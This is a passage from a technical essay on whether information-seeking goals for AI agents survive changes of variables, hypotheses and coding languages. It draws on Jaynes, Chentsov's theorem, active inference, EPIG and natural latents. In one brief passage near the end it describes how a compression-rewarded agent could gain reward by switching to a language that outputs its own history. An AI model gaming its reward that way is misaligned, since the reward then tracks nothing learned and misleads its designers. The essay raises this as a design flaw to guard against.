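Relative entropy is the average logarithm of the ratio between two densities. A change of variables divides both densities by the same factor at each point, so the ratio and its average logarithm stay the same. Mutual information is the relative entropy between the joint distribution of two variables and the distribution they would have if they were independent, so it doesn't change either. Expected information gain is the mutual information between the agent's observations and the hidden quantities it wants to learn about, so an invertible change of variables for either one leaves its value and the resulting ranking of actions unchanged.

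This is another reason to define information gain by relative entropy rather than by the fall in entropy, which Leike uses for a single observation. Suppose the agent has a tile from machine A and a gauge that shows whether its side is longer than 1 cm. Either result halves the range of possible side lengths.

| Gauge result | Fall in entropy, using lengths | Fall in entropy, using areas | Relative entropy, using either |
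|---|---|---|---|
| Longer than 1 cm | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Shorter than 1 cm | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Average | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

An agent whose reward is the fall in entropy gets one bit for finding that a tile is long if its model uses length, but nothing if its model uses area.

Merging states isn't invertible, and there the guarantee is weaker. According to the data processing inequality, if the agent computes $Z$ from $Y$ alone, then $Z$ can't tell it more about $X$ than $Y$ did:

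$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$$

Relative entropy follows the same rule. Merging states never increases it, so splitting them never decreases it. Distinguishing shades of red didn't change the information gain because a red ball's shade gave no evidence about which urn it came from. If urn A held only crimson balls and urn B only blue and scarlet ones, any ball would identify its urn, and the expected gain would rise from 0.311 bits to 1 bit.

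Merging can also change the ranking of actions, because some lose more expected information than others. Suppose another unlabelled urn holds either all crimson or all scarlet balls, with equal probability. An agent that distinguishes the shades expects 1 bit from drawing a ball from it. An agent that lumps them together expects 0 bits, so it chooses the original urn, from which it expects 0.311 bits.

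No information is lost if the merged description is a sufficient statistic. *Chentsov's theorem for exponential families* (Dowty, 2017) defines this as a function of the data such that, once its value is known, the rest of the data has the same distribution under every model being considered. If an agent draws ten balls from the unlabelled urn, replacing each one, the number of reds is a sufficient statistic. Given that number, every order of the colours is equally likely for either urn, so an agent that discards the order gains as much information about which urn it has as one that keeps it.

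### Jaynes's reference measure

The physicist E. T. Jaynes (1968), in *Prior Probabilities*, thought that differential entropy was simply the wrong formula. Nobody had derived it. The theorem that justifies entropy as a measure of information covers only discrete distributions, so Jaynes started with discrete points and packed them more and more tightly. The entropy of the points grows without limit as they become denser, but after subtracting the part that depends only on their number, one is left with

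$$H_c=-\int p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{m(x)}\,dx$$

The new function $m(x)$ is proportional to the density of the points in the limit. It transforms as $p(x)$ does when the variable changes, so $H_c$ is invariant. Multiplying $m$ by a constant shifts every value of $H_c$ by the same amount, so only the shape of $m$ affects the ranking.

The repair works only if the agent has some way to choose $m$. Jaynes saw this as a practical difficulty, since the conclusions depend on the choice and many quantities aren't the result of any obvious limiting process. For the tiles, three plausible choices give these values:

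| Reference measure | Machine A | Machine B | Entropy seeker runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over lengths | 1.00 | 0.58 | A |
| Uniform over areas | 1.56 | 4.87 | B |
| Proportional to 1/length | 1.44 | −2.70 | A |

The result in each row holds whether the agent calculates in lengths or areas. The results now differ by reference measure instead of by variable.

In Jaynes's account, $m$ is also the prior of someone completely ignorant of the quantity, and one can sometimes derive it from symmetry. Suppose two observers are estimating how often a random event happens, and their watches run at different speeds. If both are ignorant of the time scale, they are in the same state of knowledge and should use the same prior, even though their numbers for the rate differ by a constant factor. The only prior that meets this requirement is proportional to 1/rate. The same reasoning gives the last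 row of the table for an agent that has no idea how large tiles are. The prior also keeps the same form when the agent squares lengths to get areas, because a prior proportional to 1/length becomes one proportional to 1/area.

That is probably the best available argument for a natural reference measure, but it derives the measure from what the agent doesn't know. Once an agent learns how tile machines work, it is no longer ignorant of the scale, and the symmetry argument doesn't determine which measure it should use instead. Jaynes was also looking for a starting point for inference, where data can eventually outweigh a poor choice, but data can't correct a poor choice of $m$ in a goal.

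Caticha (2003), in *Relative Entropy and Inductive Inference*, made invariance a requirement. One of his axioms is that the coordinate system carries no information unless there is evidence that it does. Two coordinate systems can give different numbers, but they must give the same ranking of the probability distributions that a reasoner might adopt after receiving new information. The axiom concerns inference rather than action, but the same test can be applied to an information goal's ranking of actions, and differential entropy fails it in the example with the tiles.

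The coordinate axiom alone permits any formula built from the ratio $p/m$, so Caticha used two more axioms to narrow the choice. First, the reasoner should leave alone any belief that the new information doesn't concern. If there is no new information, the best distribution must be the one the reasoner already has, so $m$ has to be the prior. Second, it shouldn't matter whether the reasoner treats independent systems together or separately, which leads to the logarithm. Caticha acknowledged that starting from other special cases could lead to another formula. Caticha (2014) later concluded in *Towards an Informational Pragmatic Realism* that all entropies are relative to some prior, much as all energies are relative to a reference frame.

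The comparison with energy is less reassuring for goals, because changing the zero point of energy shifts every value equally, while changing the prior can reverse a ranking. If $m$ is a proper probability distribution, $H_c$ is the negative of relative entropy, and its maximum is zero, which an action achieves when its outcomes are distributed exactly as $m$. A repaired entropy seeker therefore wants tile sizes to follow $m$. Choosing $m$ raises the same problem as choosing a grouping for Tegmark's entropy, because a designer's choice may need translating into the agent's new model, and the agent's own choice can change with its model.

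### Chentsov's theorem

The search for a natural measure has gone better for models than for outcomes. Suppose an agent's models form a continuous family, such as coins with every possible probability of heads. The Fisher information metric measures how easily data can distinguish neighbouring models in the family. For a coin with probability $\theta$ of heads it is

$$g(\theta)=\frac{1}{\theta(1-\theta)}$$

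and the relative entropy between nearby coins is approximately $\tfrac12 g(\theta)\,(d\theta)^2$, in natural units. The step from a 1 percent chance of heads to 2 percent is about sixteen times as large, in relative entropy, as the step from 50 percent to 51. Rewriting the probabilities as odds changes the formula for $g$ but not the distances.

In the original version of Chentsov's theorem, as Dowty states it, the Fisher metric and its constant multiples are the only metrics defined on all models with finitely many possible observations that every sufficient statistic leaves unchanged. A metric here is a smooth rule for measuring small distances. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to continuous data. One version, for compact spaces of two or more dimensions, requires only that the metric be unchanged by smooth changes of variable with smooth inverses. Dowty used the central limit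 theorem to prove a version for exponential families, which include the normal distributions and coin-flip models. *Information geometry and sufficient statistics* (2012) characterises the Fisher metric as the only metric of its type that never grows when someone coarsens the data, for example by merging states, or randomises it.

This partly answers Taylor's complaint that choosing a measure for translating between world models looks like a preference. For small differences between models, anyone who accepts Chentsov's conditions can choose only the overall scale. But many measures agree with the Fisher metric for small differences and disagree with each other for large ones, as the two directions of relative entropy do. The step from four cells to five, or from classical to quantum physics, is a large difference.

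The volume that the metric assigns to each region of parameter space can also serve as a reference measure for beliefs about a model's parameters. For the coin, this measure has density proportional to $1/\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$. Other principled arguments give different measures for the same coin. Laplace used a uniform distribution to represent complete ignorance of such a probability, and Jaynes derived $1/(\theta(1-\theta))$ by imagining a population so confused by conflicting information that new evidence left its spread of opinions unchanged.

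Chentsov's theorem provides nothing comparable for outcomes, such as the sizes of tiles. *Fluctuation geometry* (Velazquez, 2011) notes that the analogy between parameters and outcomes fails here, and proposes constructing a metric on outcomes from the probability distribution itself. That would give a continuous entropy that doesn't depend on the choice of variable. But the metric would differ between distributions, so an agent would score each machine using a metric built from that machine's own distribution. It isn't obvious why an entropy seeker should choose between two machines by comparing those scores.

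### Surprise, for one outcome and for several

Surprisal has the same dependence on variables as differential entropy, but whether it matters depends on what the agent is comparing. For a continuous observation,

$$-\log_2 p_Y(y)=-\log_2 p_X(x)+\log_2\left|\frac{dy}{dx}\right|$$

The last term depends on the observation and on the change of variable, but not on the model. Suppose the agent measures a tile with a side of 1.5 cm and compares two models, one with sides uniform between 0 and 2 cm and one with sides uniform between 1 and 2 cm. The measurement has a surprisal of 1 bit under the first model and 0 bits under the second. If the agent uses area instead of side length, both surprisals rise by 1.585 bits, and the second model is still better by 1 bit. A goal of finding the model that makes the data least surprising therefore survives any invertible change of variable.

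The same cancellation applies to compression progress, which compares two codes for one history, as long as the agent uses the same variables and precision for both. If it switched from centimetres to metres between the old code and the new, the calculated length would fall by 6.64 bits per tile, and the agent would be rewarded without having learned anything. In an actual file, the saving would come from recording the tiles less precisely.

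The extra term no longer cancels when the agent chooses between actions, because it is comparing different outcomes. Expected surprisal is entropy, so an agent that avoids surprise makes the entropy seeker's mistake in reverse. It runs machine B if it thinks in lengths and machine A if it thinks in areas.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, showed that a common method of detecting anomalies is unreliable even with a perfect model, because an invertible change of variables can alter which points have low density. In this method, engineers train a model on normal data and flag anything with a low density. Other researchers had found that models trained on one collection of images failed to flag images from a quite different collection, and tended to attribute this to imperfect models.

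In a three-dimensional normal distribution, the centre is the densest point in ordinary coordinates. If the same points are described by their distance and direction from the centre, the density there is zero. Replacing a one-dimensional quantity with its percentile makes every outcome equally dense, and so equally surprising. A subtler test, which flags data whose average surprisal is far from its expected value under the model, then flags nothing. Le Lan and Dinh also showed how to construct a variable that gives the points almost any chosen densities, including ones that reverse the original order.

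Le Lan and Dinh argued that whether something is an anomaly shouldn't depend on an arbitrary representation, at least for a method with unlimited data and capacity. Good representations arguably aren't arbitrary, because people choose them to reflect what matters. Le Lan and Dinh would largely agree, since they recommend stating such prior knowledge explicitly. But for a surprise-avoiding agent, this means that low surprise is a goal only in combination with a representation, and the agent may well replace that representation when it improves its world model.

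### Free energy

*A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (Biehl, Pollock and Kanai, 2021) expresses variational free energy for continuous variables as surprisal plus a relative entropy. Under a change of variable, the relative entropy stays the same but the surprisal shifts. When the agent is interpreting an observation it has already made, the shift is the same for every belief it might adopt, so the best belief doesn't change.

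A limited agent might still take a different route to that belief. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary gradient descent, which improves a belief in small steps, can follow a different path when the same beliefs are written in other parameters. An agent that stops early could then end up with different beliefs. The paper's remedy is to measure each step with the Fisher metric. It applies this to sparse autoencoders, which decompose a neural network's internal activity into interpretable features. Ordinary steps learn rare features slowly, and the paper proves that the correction gives rare and common features the same local learning rate.

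Choosing actions is harder because it involves expected free energy, $G$. *A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) splits $G$ either into information gain and the expected log probability of the preferred outcomes, or into ambiguity (the expected noise) and risk (the relative entropy between predicted and preferred outcomes). For continuous observations, information gain and risk stay the same under a change of variable. The expected log of the preferred density and the ambiguity both shift by the expected log of the Jacobian, so $G$ shifts by an amount that depends on the action.

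Suppose an active inference agent has nothing left to learn from either tile machine. It likes large tiles, and its preferred density is twice as high for sides between 6 and 12 cm as for sides between 0 and 6 cm. When it switches from side lengths to areas, it converts this preference correctly.

| | Machine A | Machine B | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk, using either variable | 3.170 | 2.585 | |
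| Ambiguity, using lengths | 1.000 | 0.585 | |
| Ambiguity, using areas | 1.557 | 4.869 | |
| Expected free energy, using lengths (lower is better) | 4.170 | 3.170 | B |
| Expected free energy, using areas (lower is better) | 4.727 | 7.454 | A |

The agent has switched from the machine that makes large tiles to the one that makes small tiles, although it still prefers large ones. An agent that minimised risk alone would have kept running machine B.

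With discrete observations there is no Jacobian, but splitting states can cause the same reversal. The active inference agent that preferred red to blue by nine to one drew from urn A, where $G$ was 0.152 bits, compared with 0.633 for the unlabelled urn. Suppose it starts to distinguish four shades of red and divides its preference for red equally among them. Each red draw now adds 2 more bits to $G$, because each shade has a quarter of red's preferred probability. Urn A always gives a red ball, so its $G$ rises by the full 2 bits to 2.152, while $G$ for the unlabelled urn rises to only 2.133. The agent therefore switches to the unlabelled urn, although its overall preference for red hasn't changed.

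Defenders of active inference don't seem to have answered this objection directly. Friston's monograph, *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), derives expected free energy as an upper bound on the surprisal of future states. Since surprisal depends on the choice of variable, a bound on it generally will too. The closest reply may be *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), which interprets the theory by dividing continuous space and time into discrete bins, so that the agent can score its plans in the usual way. If the bins are fixed, a change of variable only relabels them. But someone has to choose the bins, and choosing their widths amounts to choosing Jaynes's reference measure.

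A second possible reply uses the Fisher metric. *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (Millidge, Seth and Buckley, 2021) describes how recent versions of the theory treat a system's internal states as points in a space of beliefs about the outside world, and use the Fisher metric to measure distances between them. This gives the beliefs a geometry that doesn't depend on how they are parameterized, but it doesn't fix the problem with $G$, which comes from the outcomes.

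A better defence might appeal to physics. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai note that the versions of the theory they examined assume random noise of constant strength. If noise of constant strength affects the side of a tile, the noise in its area will be stronger for larger tiles, so the assumption favours some variables over others. A defender could argue that the favoured variables are the right ones for measuring surprise. But the agent would then need a model of the noise to identify them, and it might have to change variables whenever it revised that model.

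Biehl, Pollock and Kanai separately dispute the theory's claim that self-organising systems must behave as if they were performing Bayesian inference. They say their objections don't affect agents designed from the start to minimise expected free energy. The dependence on variables does affect those agents.

### The measures compared

In the table, "all three" means the goal stays defined and keeps both its number and its ranking. "Defined only" means the goal stays defined, but its number and ranking can both change. The column for new variables covers invertible changes, such as from length to area, and the last column assumes the agent splits or merges its observations.

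| Measure | Relabelling | New continuous variable | Splitting or merging states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete entropy | All three | Does not apply | Defined only |
| Differential entropy | All three | Defined only; ranking also survives a change of units if every action yields the same number of measurements | Does not apply |
| Entropy relative to a reference measure | All three | All three, if the agent converts the measure too | Defined only, unless the detail is equally distributed under both |
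| Relative entropy and expected information gain | All three | All three | Defined only, unless the detail is irrelevant to the hypotheses |
| Compression progress | All three | All three, if both codes use the same variable and precision | Defined only, unless both codes treat the detail alike |
| Difference in surprisal between models, for one observation | All three | All three | Defined only, unless the models treat the detail alike |
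| Expected surprisal of an action | All three | Defined only | Defined only |
| Expected free energy of an action | All three | Defined only | Defined only |

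## Do they change when two models predict the same things but explain them differently?

Replacing an agent's hypotheses with different ones can change its expected information gain, even if the new hypotheses lead to exactly the same predictions. Rewriting the same hypotheses in other variables doesn't change it. Entropy and surprisal depend only on the predictions, so they stay the same if the predictions do.

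### One coin, two explanations

Suppose an agent is about to see three coin tosses. Under model A it has one hypothesis, that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Under model B it has eight hypotheses, one for each possible sequence of results, and gives each a probability of 1/8.

The two models make the same predictions. Both assign every sequence a probability of 1/8. They also assign heads a probability of 1/2 on each toss, whatever came before, because half of the sequences still possible under model B continue with heads. So each toss has a surprisal of 1 bit under either model.

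The information gain is different. An agent with model A learns nothing from a toss, because its only hypothesis starts with a probability of 1 and keeps it. An agent with model B starts with eight possible sequences, and each of the three tosses rules out half of those that remain, which is a gain of 1 bit per toss. A draw from the unlabelled urn gains 0.311 bits, so the information seeker KL-KSA, given a choice between the two, draws from the urn if it has model A and tosses the coin if it has model B. Its goal is defined under both models, but switching models changes both the information gain from a toss and which action the agent prefers.

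Each toss has 1 bit of entropy. In model A, the whole bit is noise, while in model B it is all uncertainty about which sequence is the true one. Model C falls in between. It also has a hypothesis for each sequence, but each hypothesis gives every result in its sequence a probability of only 3/4. Averaged over the eight hypotheses, every toss is still fair, but KL-KSA now expects 0.189 bits of information from it and prefers the urn. Changing the 3/4 can produce any value from 0 to 1 bit without altering any prediction.

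This affects how to read the proof by Orseau and colleagues that KL-KSA doesn't treat noise as information. In that proof, noise means the uncertainty left within a single hypothesis. An agent that models television static as one of a vast number of fixed recordings has no such uncertainty. It is uncertain only about which recording it is seeing, so it would gain information from every flicker and watch the static as the entropy seeker does.

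One could defend model B's number by saying that model B describes a different world, in which someone chose the results beforehand and perhaps sealed them in an envelope. This would be a good reason to treat the models differently if the agent could open the envelope, but then the models would make different predictions about what the agent would find inside.

If there is no envelope, evidence can't settle which model to use. An agent that starts with even odds between A and B will still have even odds after three tosses, because each result has the same probability under both models. It expects 0.5 bits from each toss, so it prefers the coin to the urn. If it had started with a probability above about 0.69 for model A, it would prefer the urn, and no toss could change that preference.

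Wentworth and Lorell connect this kind of indeterminacy with the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who wrote in 1975 about systems of the world that fit the same observations. Two such systems can have very different internal structures and still agree on everything anyone could test. Either system will do for someone who only wants forecasts, but KL-KSA's choice between the coin and the urn depends on which one it happens to use.

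### The other information goals

Entropy seeking and surprise avoidance give the same values and rankings under both models. Expected free energy doesn't, because it includes the information the agent expects to gain about hidden states. Suppose an active inference agent has no preference between heads and tails or between red and blue. Its expected free energy for the coin is 1 bit with model A and 0 bits with model B, compared with 0.689 bits for the urn. Lower is better, so the agent chooses the urn with model A and the coin with model B, as it would under KL-KSA.

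Biehl and colleagues treat knowledge seeking as learning about a model's parameters. They note that one could also include the hyperparameters, which govern the prior over the parameters, but they leave the hyperparameters out. Either choice gives a well-defined goal, but the two goals can assign different values to the same experiment.

Compression progress differs between the two models only if the reward ignores the bits needed to record the agent's hypothesis. After three tosses, an agent with model B has one hypothesis left, which predicts all three results with certainty, so it can encode them in 0 bits instead of the 3 it needed before. But recording which of the eight hypotheses is left takes 3 bits, so if the reward counts those, there is no saving under either model. If it ignores them, the agent gets a reward of 1 bit per toss with model B and nothing with model A.

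### Programs or environments

Few people would model a coin as a list of fixed sequences, but something similar happens in Solomonoff induction, which has two standard definitions. In one, the hypotheses are deterministic programs for a universal computer, and a program of $\ell$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell}$. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. In the other, the hypotheses are environments that may be random, and the prior is a weighted average of their predictions:

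$$M(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x\ldots}2^{-\ell(p)}\qquad\qquad \xi(x)=\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(x)$$

The second sum includes every distribution that a computer can approximate from below, including those whose probabilities add up to less than 1.

Researchers already knew that the two kinds of prior agree up to constant factors. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, proved that the two kinds form the same set, apart from the value given to the empty string. Every prior built from programs equals some weighted average of all the environments, and every such average whose weights a computer can approximate from below equals the prior of some universal computer.

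The first half of the proof generalizes the coin example. A program for the universal computer begins with a code that picks out a simpler machine, and the rest of the program is that machine's input. Together, the programs that begin with the same code contribute the code's weight times the distribution of the machine's outputs on random input. One of these machines copies its input to its output. Each of its programs prints a fixed sequence, as in model B, but together they give the distribution of a fair coin, as in model A. In the second half, Wood and colleagues start with any given weights and construct a universal computer whose codes have the right lengths to reproduce them.

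The "non" in the title refers to a third definition, which only requires that, for each environment, the prior give every string at least some fixed fraction of the probability that the environment gives it. The standard convergence proofs need only this, but it admits more priors than the other two definitions. Wood and colleagues construct a prior of the third kind that gives zero probability to the output stopping before the first bit. No prior built from programs can do this, because every such prior gives some probability to the output stopping after any given string, including the empty one.

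The paper shows that the same predictions can come from either kind of hypothesis, but it concerns priors over strings and doesn't discuss actions or information gain. We have to apply the formula for information gain to this result to see that information gain depends on how hypotheses are defined. As *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out, a mixture of deterministic hypotheses need not be deterministic. An agent that counts programs as its hypotheses therefore treats all of its uncertainty as something to learn about, while an agent that counts environments first subtracts the uncertainty due to noise.

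A difference in explanation alone doesn't matter to AIXI, the ideal reward-seeking agent. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) defines AIXI with a sum over deterministic programs and remarks that this automatically includes noisy environments, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones. This is enough for AIXI because its expected reward depends only on what the mixture predicts, but it isn't enough for KL-KSA, whose goal also depends on which environments make up the mixture.

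### Information about predictions

One way to repair the goal is to measure information about future observations instead of hypotheses. This idea is used in active learning, where an algorithm chooses which examples people label for it to learn from. A popular method, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), picks the example whose label has the highest expected information about the model's parameters. Its formula is the same as KL-KSA's for a single observation, with parameter settings as the hypotheses.

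*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) argues that much of this information can be useless for prediction. In one example, a model has to learn an unknown smooth curve from noisy measurements, but only the curve's values at inputs between 0 and 1 matter. Suppose the algorithm measures the curve at the points $M, 2M, \ldots, M^2$. If $M$ is large, these points are so far apart that each measurement gives about half a bit of new information about the curve. As $M$ increases, the total information grows without limit, while the information about the part between 0 and 1 shrinks to zero.

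Their alternative is expected predictive information gain, or EPIG. If $y$ is the label of the example $x$ that the algorithm might ask about, and $y_*$ is the label of a target example $x_*$ that it may later have to predict, then

$$\mathrm{EPIG}(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Big[D\big(p(y,y_*\mid x,x_*)\,\|\,p(y\mid x)\,p(y_*\mid x_*)\big)\Big]$$

This is the mutual information between the two labels, averaged over the targets. The model may use parameters to calculate these probabilities, but the parameters don't appear in the formula, so two models that make the same joint predictions give the same result.

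Models A and B no longer differ on the coin. Under both models, each pair of results has probability 1/4, so one toss gives no information about another. A draw from the unlabelled urn gives 0.074 bits about the colour of the next ball, so the agent chooses the urn under either model.

The models have to agree about combinations of observations, though, not only about each one separately. In model D, the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. This model also gives heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss, but the result of that toss determines all the others.

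| Model | Surprisal of first toss | Information about hypotheses | Information about the next toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: one fair coin | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| B: eight fixed sequences | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| C: eight sequences, each result 3/4 likely | 1 bit | 0.189 bits | 0 bits |
| D: two heads or two tails | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

B and D score the same on information about hypotheses, even though the first toss doesn't help the agent predict anything under B and lets it predict everything under D.

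The urn's value fell from 0.311 bits to 0.074 because one future ball reveals only part of what the agent could learn about the urn. If the target is the colours of the next ten balls together, the value rises to 0.309 bits. Kirsch, Rainforth and Gal (2021), in *Test Distribution—Aware Active Learning*, showed that this joint version can never exceed the information about the parameters. They trace both versions to David MacKay's 1992 work.

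Bickford Smith and colleagues found that the difference mattered in practice. In one experiment, an algorithm selected up to 50 points to label from a pool of 100,000. BALD tended to pick points at the far edges of the pool, whether or not they were relevant, and did much worse than random selection. EPIG did well, and it also had a large advantage when the task was to tell handwritten 1s from 7s but the pool contained all ten digits.

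### The price of measuring predictions

EPIG needs a distribution over the predictions that matter. The agent's probabilities don't determine this distribution, and the choice can change how the agent ranks its actions. Suppose the agent can draw from the usual unlabelled urn or from a second urn whose balls are either all crimson or all scarlet, with equal probability. A ball from the second urn gives 1 bit about the next ball from that urn and nothing about the first urn. The agent draws from the second urn if more than about 7 percent of the predictions that matter concern it, and otherwise draws from the first.

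In active learning, the pool of candidates is often a sensible default source of targets for EPIG. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that EPIG still performed well when they drew its targets from that pool. But an agent choosing its own experiments has no such pool. If a designer supplies the targets, the goal is partly about things in the world, such as the balls in a particular urn, and the agent may have to translate it after changing its model. For a fixed target, EPIG is defined, and its value and its ranking of experiments stay the same whenever the joint predictions do. KL-KSA doesn't guarantee all of this, but it also doesn't require a target as an extra part of the goal.

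The agent could instead try to predict whatever it will observe in its own future. This needs no designer's list, but the agent can influence what it will observe. It could toss the coin, write down the result and plan to look at the note later. The toss would then give a full bit of information about a future observation under both model A and model B, so the agent would again have a reason to toss coins.

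### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell ask which parts of an explanation are guaranteed to have a counterpart in every other explanation of the same observations. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who agree about two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may use different latent variables to explain them. Alice and Bob could also be one agent before and after it changes its model.

Both explanations have to satisfy a condition called mediation, which means that the two observations are independent once the value of the latent variable is known. The latent therefore accounts for everything that connects them. For example, the bias of a die mediates between its rolls. The second condition, redundancy, requires that each observation alone be enough to determine the latent. For example, the colour of a bicycle in a photograph can be read from any of several small patches of the picture.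 A natural latent satisfies both conditions.

According to the theorem, Alice can guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses to explain the connection, if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, each observation alone determines its value, so the observations have this value in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything they have in common, so it must determine the value too.

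The converse has a short proof. Bob can use $X_1$ itself as his latent, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ have no remaining dependence once $X_1$ is known. Alice's latent must then be a function of $X_1$. Bob could also use $X_2$, so Alice's latent must be a function of $X_2$ as well. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

The result holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes the median result, and then repeats the process with the same coin. The two medians nearly always match, and knowing one leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other. The bias mediates between the batches, so the theorem implies that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

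Temperature is the main physical example. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately large region is enough to estimate the temperature very precisely, which gives redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the detailed states of well-separated regions are close to independent, which gives mediation. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent, and any other model that makes the same predictions about two regions and explains their connection must contain enough information to work out the temperature.

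This is useful for object-level goals, such as the target temperature that de Blanc's agent had to carry into a quantum model. Under the theorem's conditions, a translation exists, and the agent could apply its old utility function to the translated temperature. If the two models also agree about how each action would affect the temperature, the goal keeps its number and its ranking. The theorem doesn't show how to find the translation, but unlike de Blanc's method, it gives a reason to think there is one right translation.

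Natural latents could help information goals too, if an agent sought information only about them and ignored the rest of its hypotheses. Any two natural latents for the same pair of observations determine each other, so two agents using different ones would agree on how much an experiment reveals about them. If each latent leaves at most $\varepsilon$ bits of uncertainty about the other, the agents' information gains can differ by at most $\varepsilon$ bits.

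This rule gives sensible answers for the coin. In model B, the true sequence mediates between the first two tosses, but neither toss alone determines it, so it isn't a natural latent. The only natural latent between those tosses is a constant, so the agent learns 0 bits about it from a toss under both A and B. In model D, either toss shows which coin it is, so the type of coin is a natural latent and the first toss is worth 1 bit. The rule is close to EPIG, because an exact natural latent is itself a function of the observations. Unlike EPIG, it doesn't require a separate list of predictions that matter, although the agent still has to decide which pairs of observations to consider.

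The choice of observations could also determine what happens to an object-level goal. If the diamond-making agent's old concept of carbon was a natural latent between two chemical tests, carbon-14 would probably count as carbon, because it forms nearly the same bonds as ordinary carbon. It might not count if one of the observations was a precise measurement of mass. For Tegmark's souls, it is hard to think of any two observations that would each have revealed the latent, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a new model will have a counterpart to them.

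Requiring the models to agree on their predictions is a serious limit, since agents often switch to a new model because it predicts better. Wentworth and Lorell allow disagreement about other observations, so a new theory can correct the old one elsewhere as long as the two agree about $X_1$ and $X_2$. But both theories must also be able to describe $X_1$ and $X_2$. In the gas example, these are the detailed states of two regions, and classical and quantum physics have different sets of detailed states. An agent moving between them would have to use something both can describe, such as instrument readings.

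Natural latents also often don't exist. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be calculated from either observation alone and the observations are independent once its value is known. Two single draws from the unlabelled urn don't meet this condition. Any pair of colours can occur, so only a constant can be calculated from either draw alone, and knowing a constant doesn't make the draws independent. Larger samples can help. The agent's average uncertainty about which urn it has falls from 0.689 bits after one draw to about 0.006 bits after ten, so the urn's contents are very nearly a natural latent between two batches of ten.

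Larger samples don't always help, however. Temperature is a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium, but an agent heating a cold room disturbs the equilibrium. The air near the heater is warmer than the air by the window, so no single temperature can be read from every part of the room. The agent's old goal might have used the average temperature, but that can't be read from each region alone, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will carry over.

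## Does compression depend on the language used and on computing power?

An agent that measures information by code length has to write its codes in some language. The best possible code for a string of data is the shortest program that outputs it, and the length of this program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the standard definition for a string $x$ and a universal computer $U$, meaning one that can imitate any other:

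$$K_U(x)=\min\{|p| : U(p)=x\}$$

The computer must be able to detect where each program ends from the program itself. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a string of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't. The chance that the shortest program for the coin tosses is at least 10 bits shorter than the string is less than one in a thousand.

The formula depends on the choice of $U$. Pi is simpler in a language with a built-in instruction for its digits than in a language without one, so it gets more weight in Solomonoff induction with the first language.

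### The invariance theorem

Suppose $U$ and $V$ are two universal languages. Since $U$ is universal, someone can write a translator in it, a program that reads any $V$ program and carries it out. Let $c$ be the translator's length. If $q$ is the shortest $V$ program for $x$, then the translator followed by $q$ is a $U$ program for $x$, with length $c+K_V(x)$. The shortest $U$ program can't be longer than this. A translator of length $c'$ in the other direction gives a matching bound, so

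$$-c'\;\le\; K_U(x)-K_V(x)\;\le\; c$$

This is the invariance theorem. The translators' lengths depend on the two languages but not on $x$, so the same bounds hold for every string. A 10,000-bit translator is ten times as long as a 1,000-bit history, but only 0.001 percent as long as a billion-bit history. Two agents with different languages will therefore agree in the long run about how many bits they need per observation.

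Two languages may disagree about which of two environments is simpler when both have short programs. Suppose the shortest program in language $U$ has 20 bits for environment A and 100 for environment B. We can define a language $V$ in which the single bit 0 is a complete program for B, and a 1 followed by any $U$ program does whatever that program does. In $V$, A takes 21 bits and B takes 1, which reverses their order. The translator that runs $U$ programs in $V$ is one bit long, but the one in the other direction needs at least 99 bits because it has to contain a program for B. In general, two strings are sure to keep their order only if their complexities differ by more than $c+c'$, the combined length of the two translators.

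A much smaller change can redirect the information seeker KL-KSA. Suppose it can open one of two boxes, each of which plays one of two tunes. In its current language, the programs for the left box's tunes are both 30 bits long, and those for the right box's tunes are 30 and 34 bits long. Each extra bit halves a hypothesis's weight, so the agent considers the left box's tunes equally likely but favors one of the right box's tunes by 16 to 1. It expects 1 bit of information from opening the left box and 0.32 bits from opening the right, so it opens the left. In a language that swaps the two boxes' program lengths, it opens the right box, even though no program's length has changed by more than 4 bits.

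If an agent rewarded for compression progress can change its language, it could also adopt one with a built-in instruction that outputs its own history, and so earn a reward nearly equal to the history's length. To prevent this, the designer has to subtract the length of the new language's description from the reward, and that description must itself be in some language.

### A ceiling on total learning

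The choice of language also determines how much an agent can ever learn. Let $\mu$ be the true environment, $w(\mu)$ its prior weight, and $\xi$ the mixture of all the agent's hypotheses. After a history $h$, Bayes's rule gives the true environment the weight

$$w(\mu\mid h)=w(\mu)\,\frac{\mu(h)}{\xi(h)}$$

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* uses this relation to prove that the weight of the true environment almost surely never sinks towards zero. Nor can it exceed 1, and taking logarithms turns this into a limit on learning:

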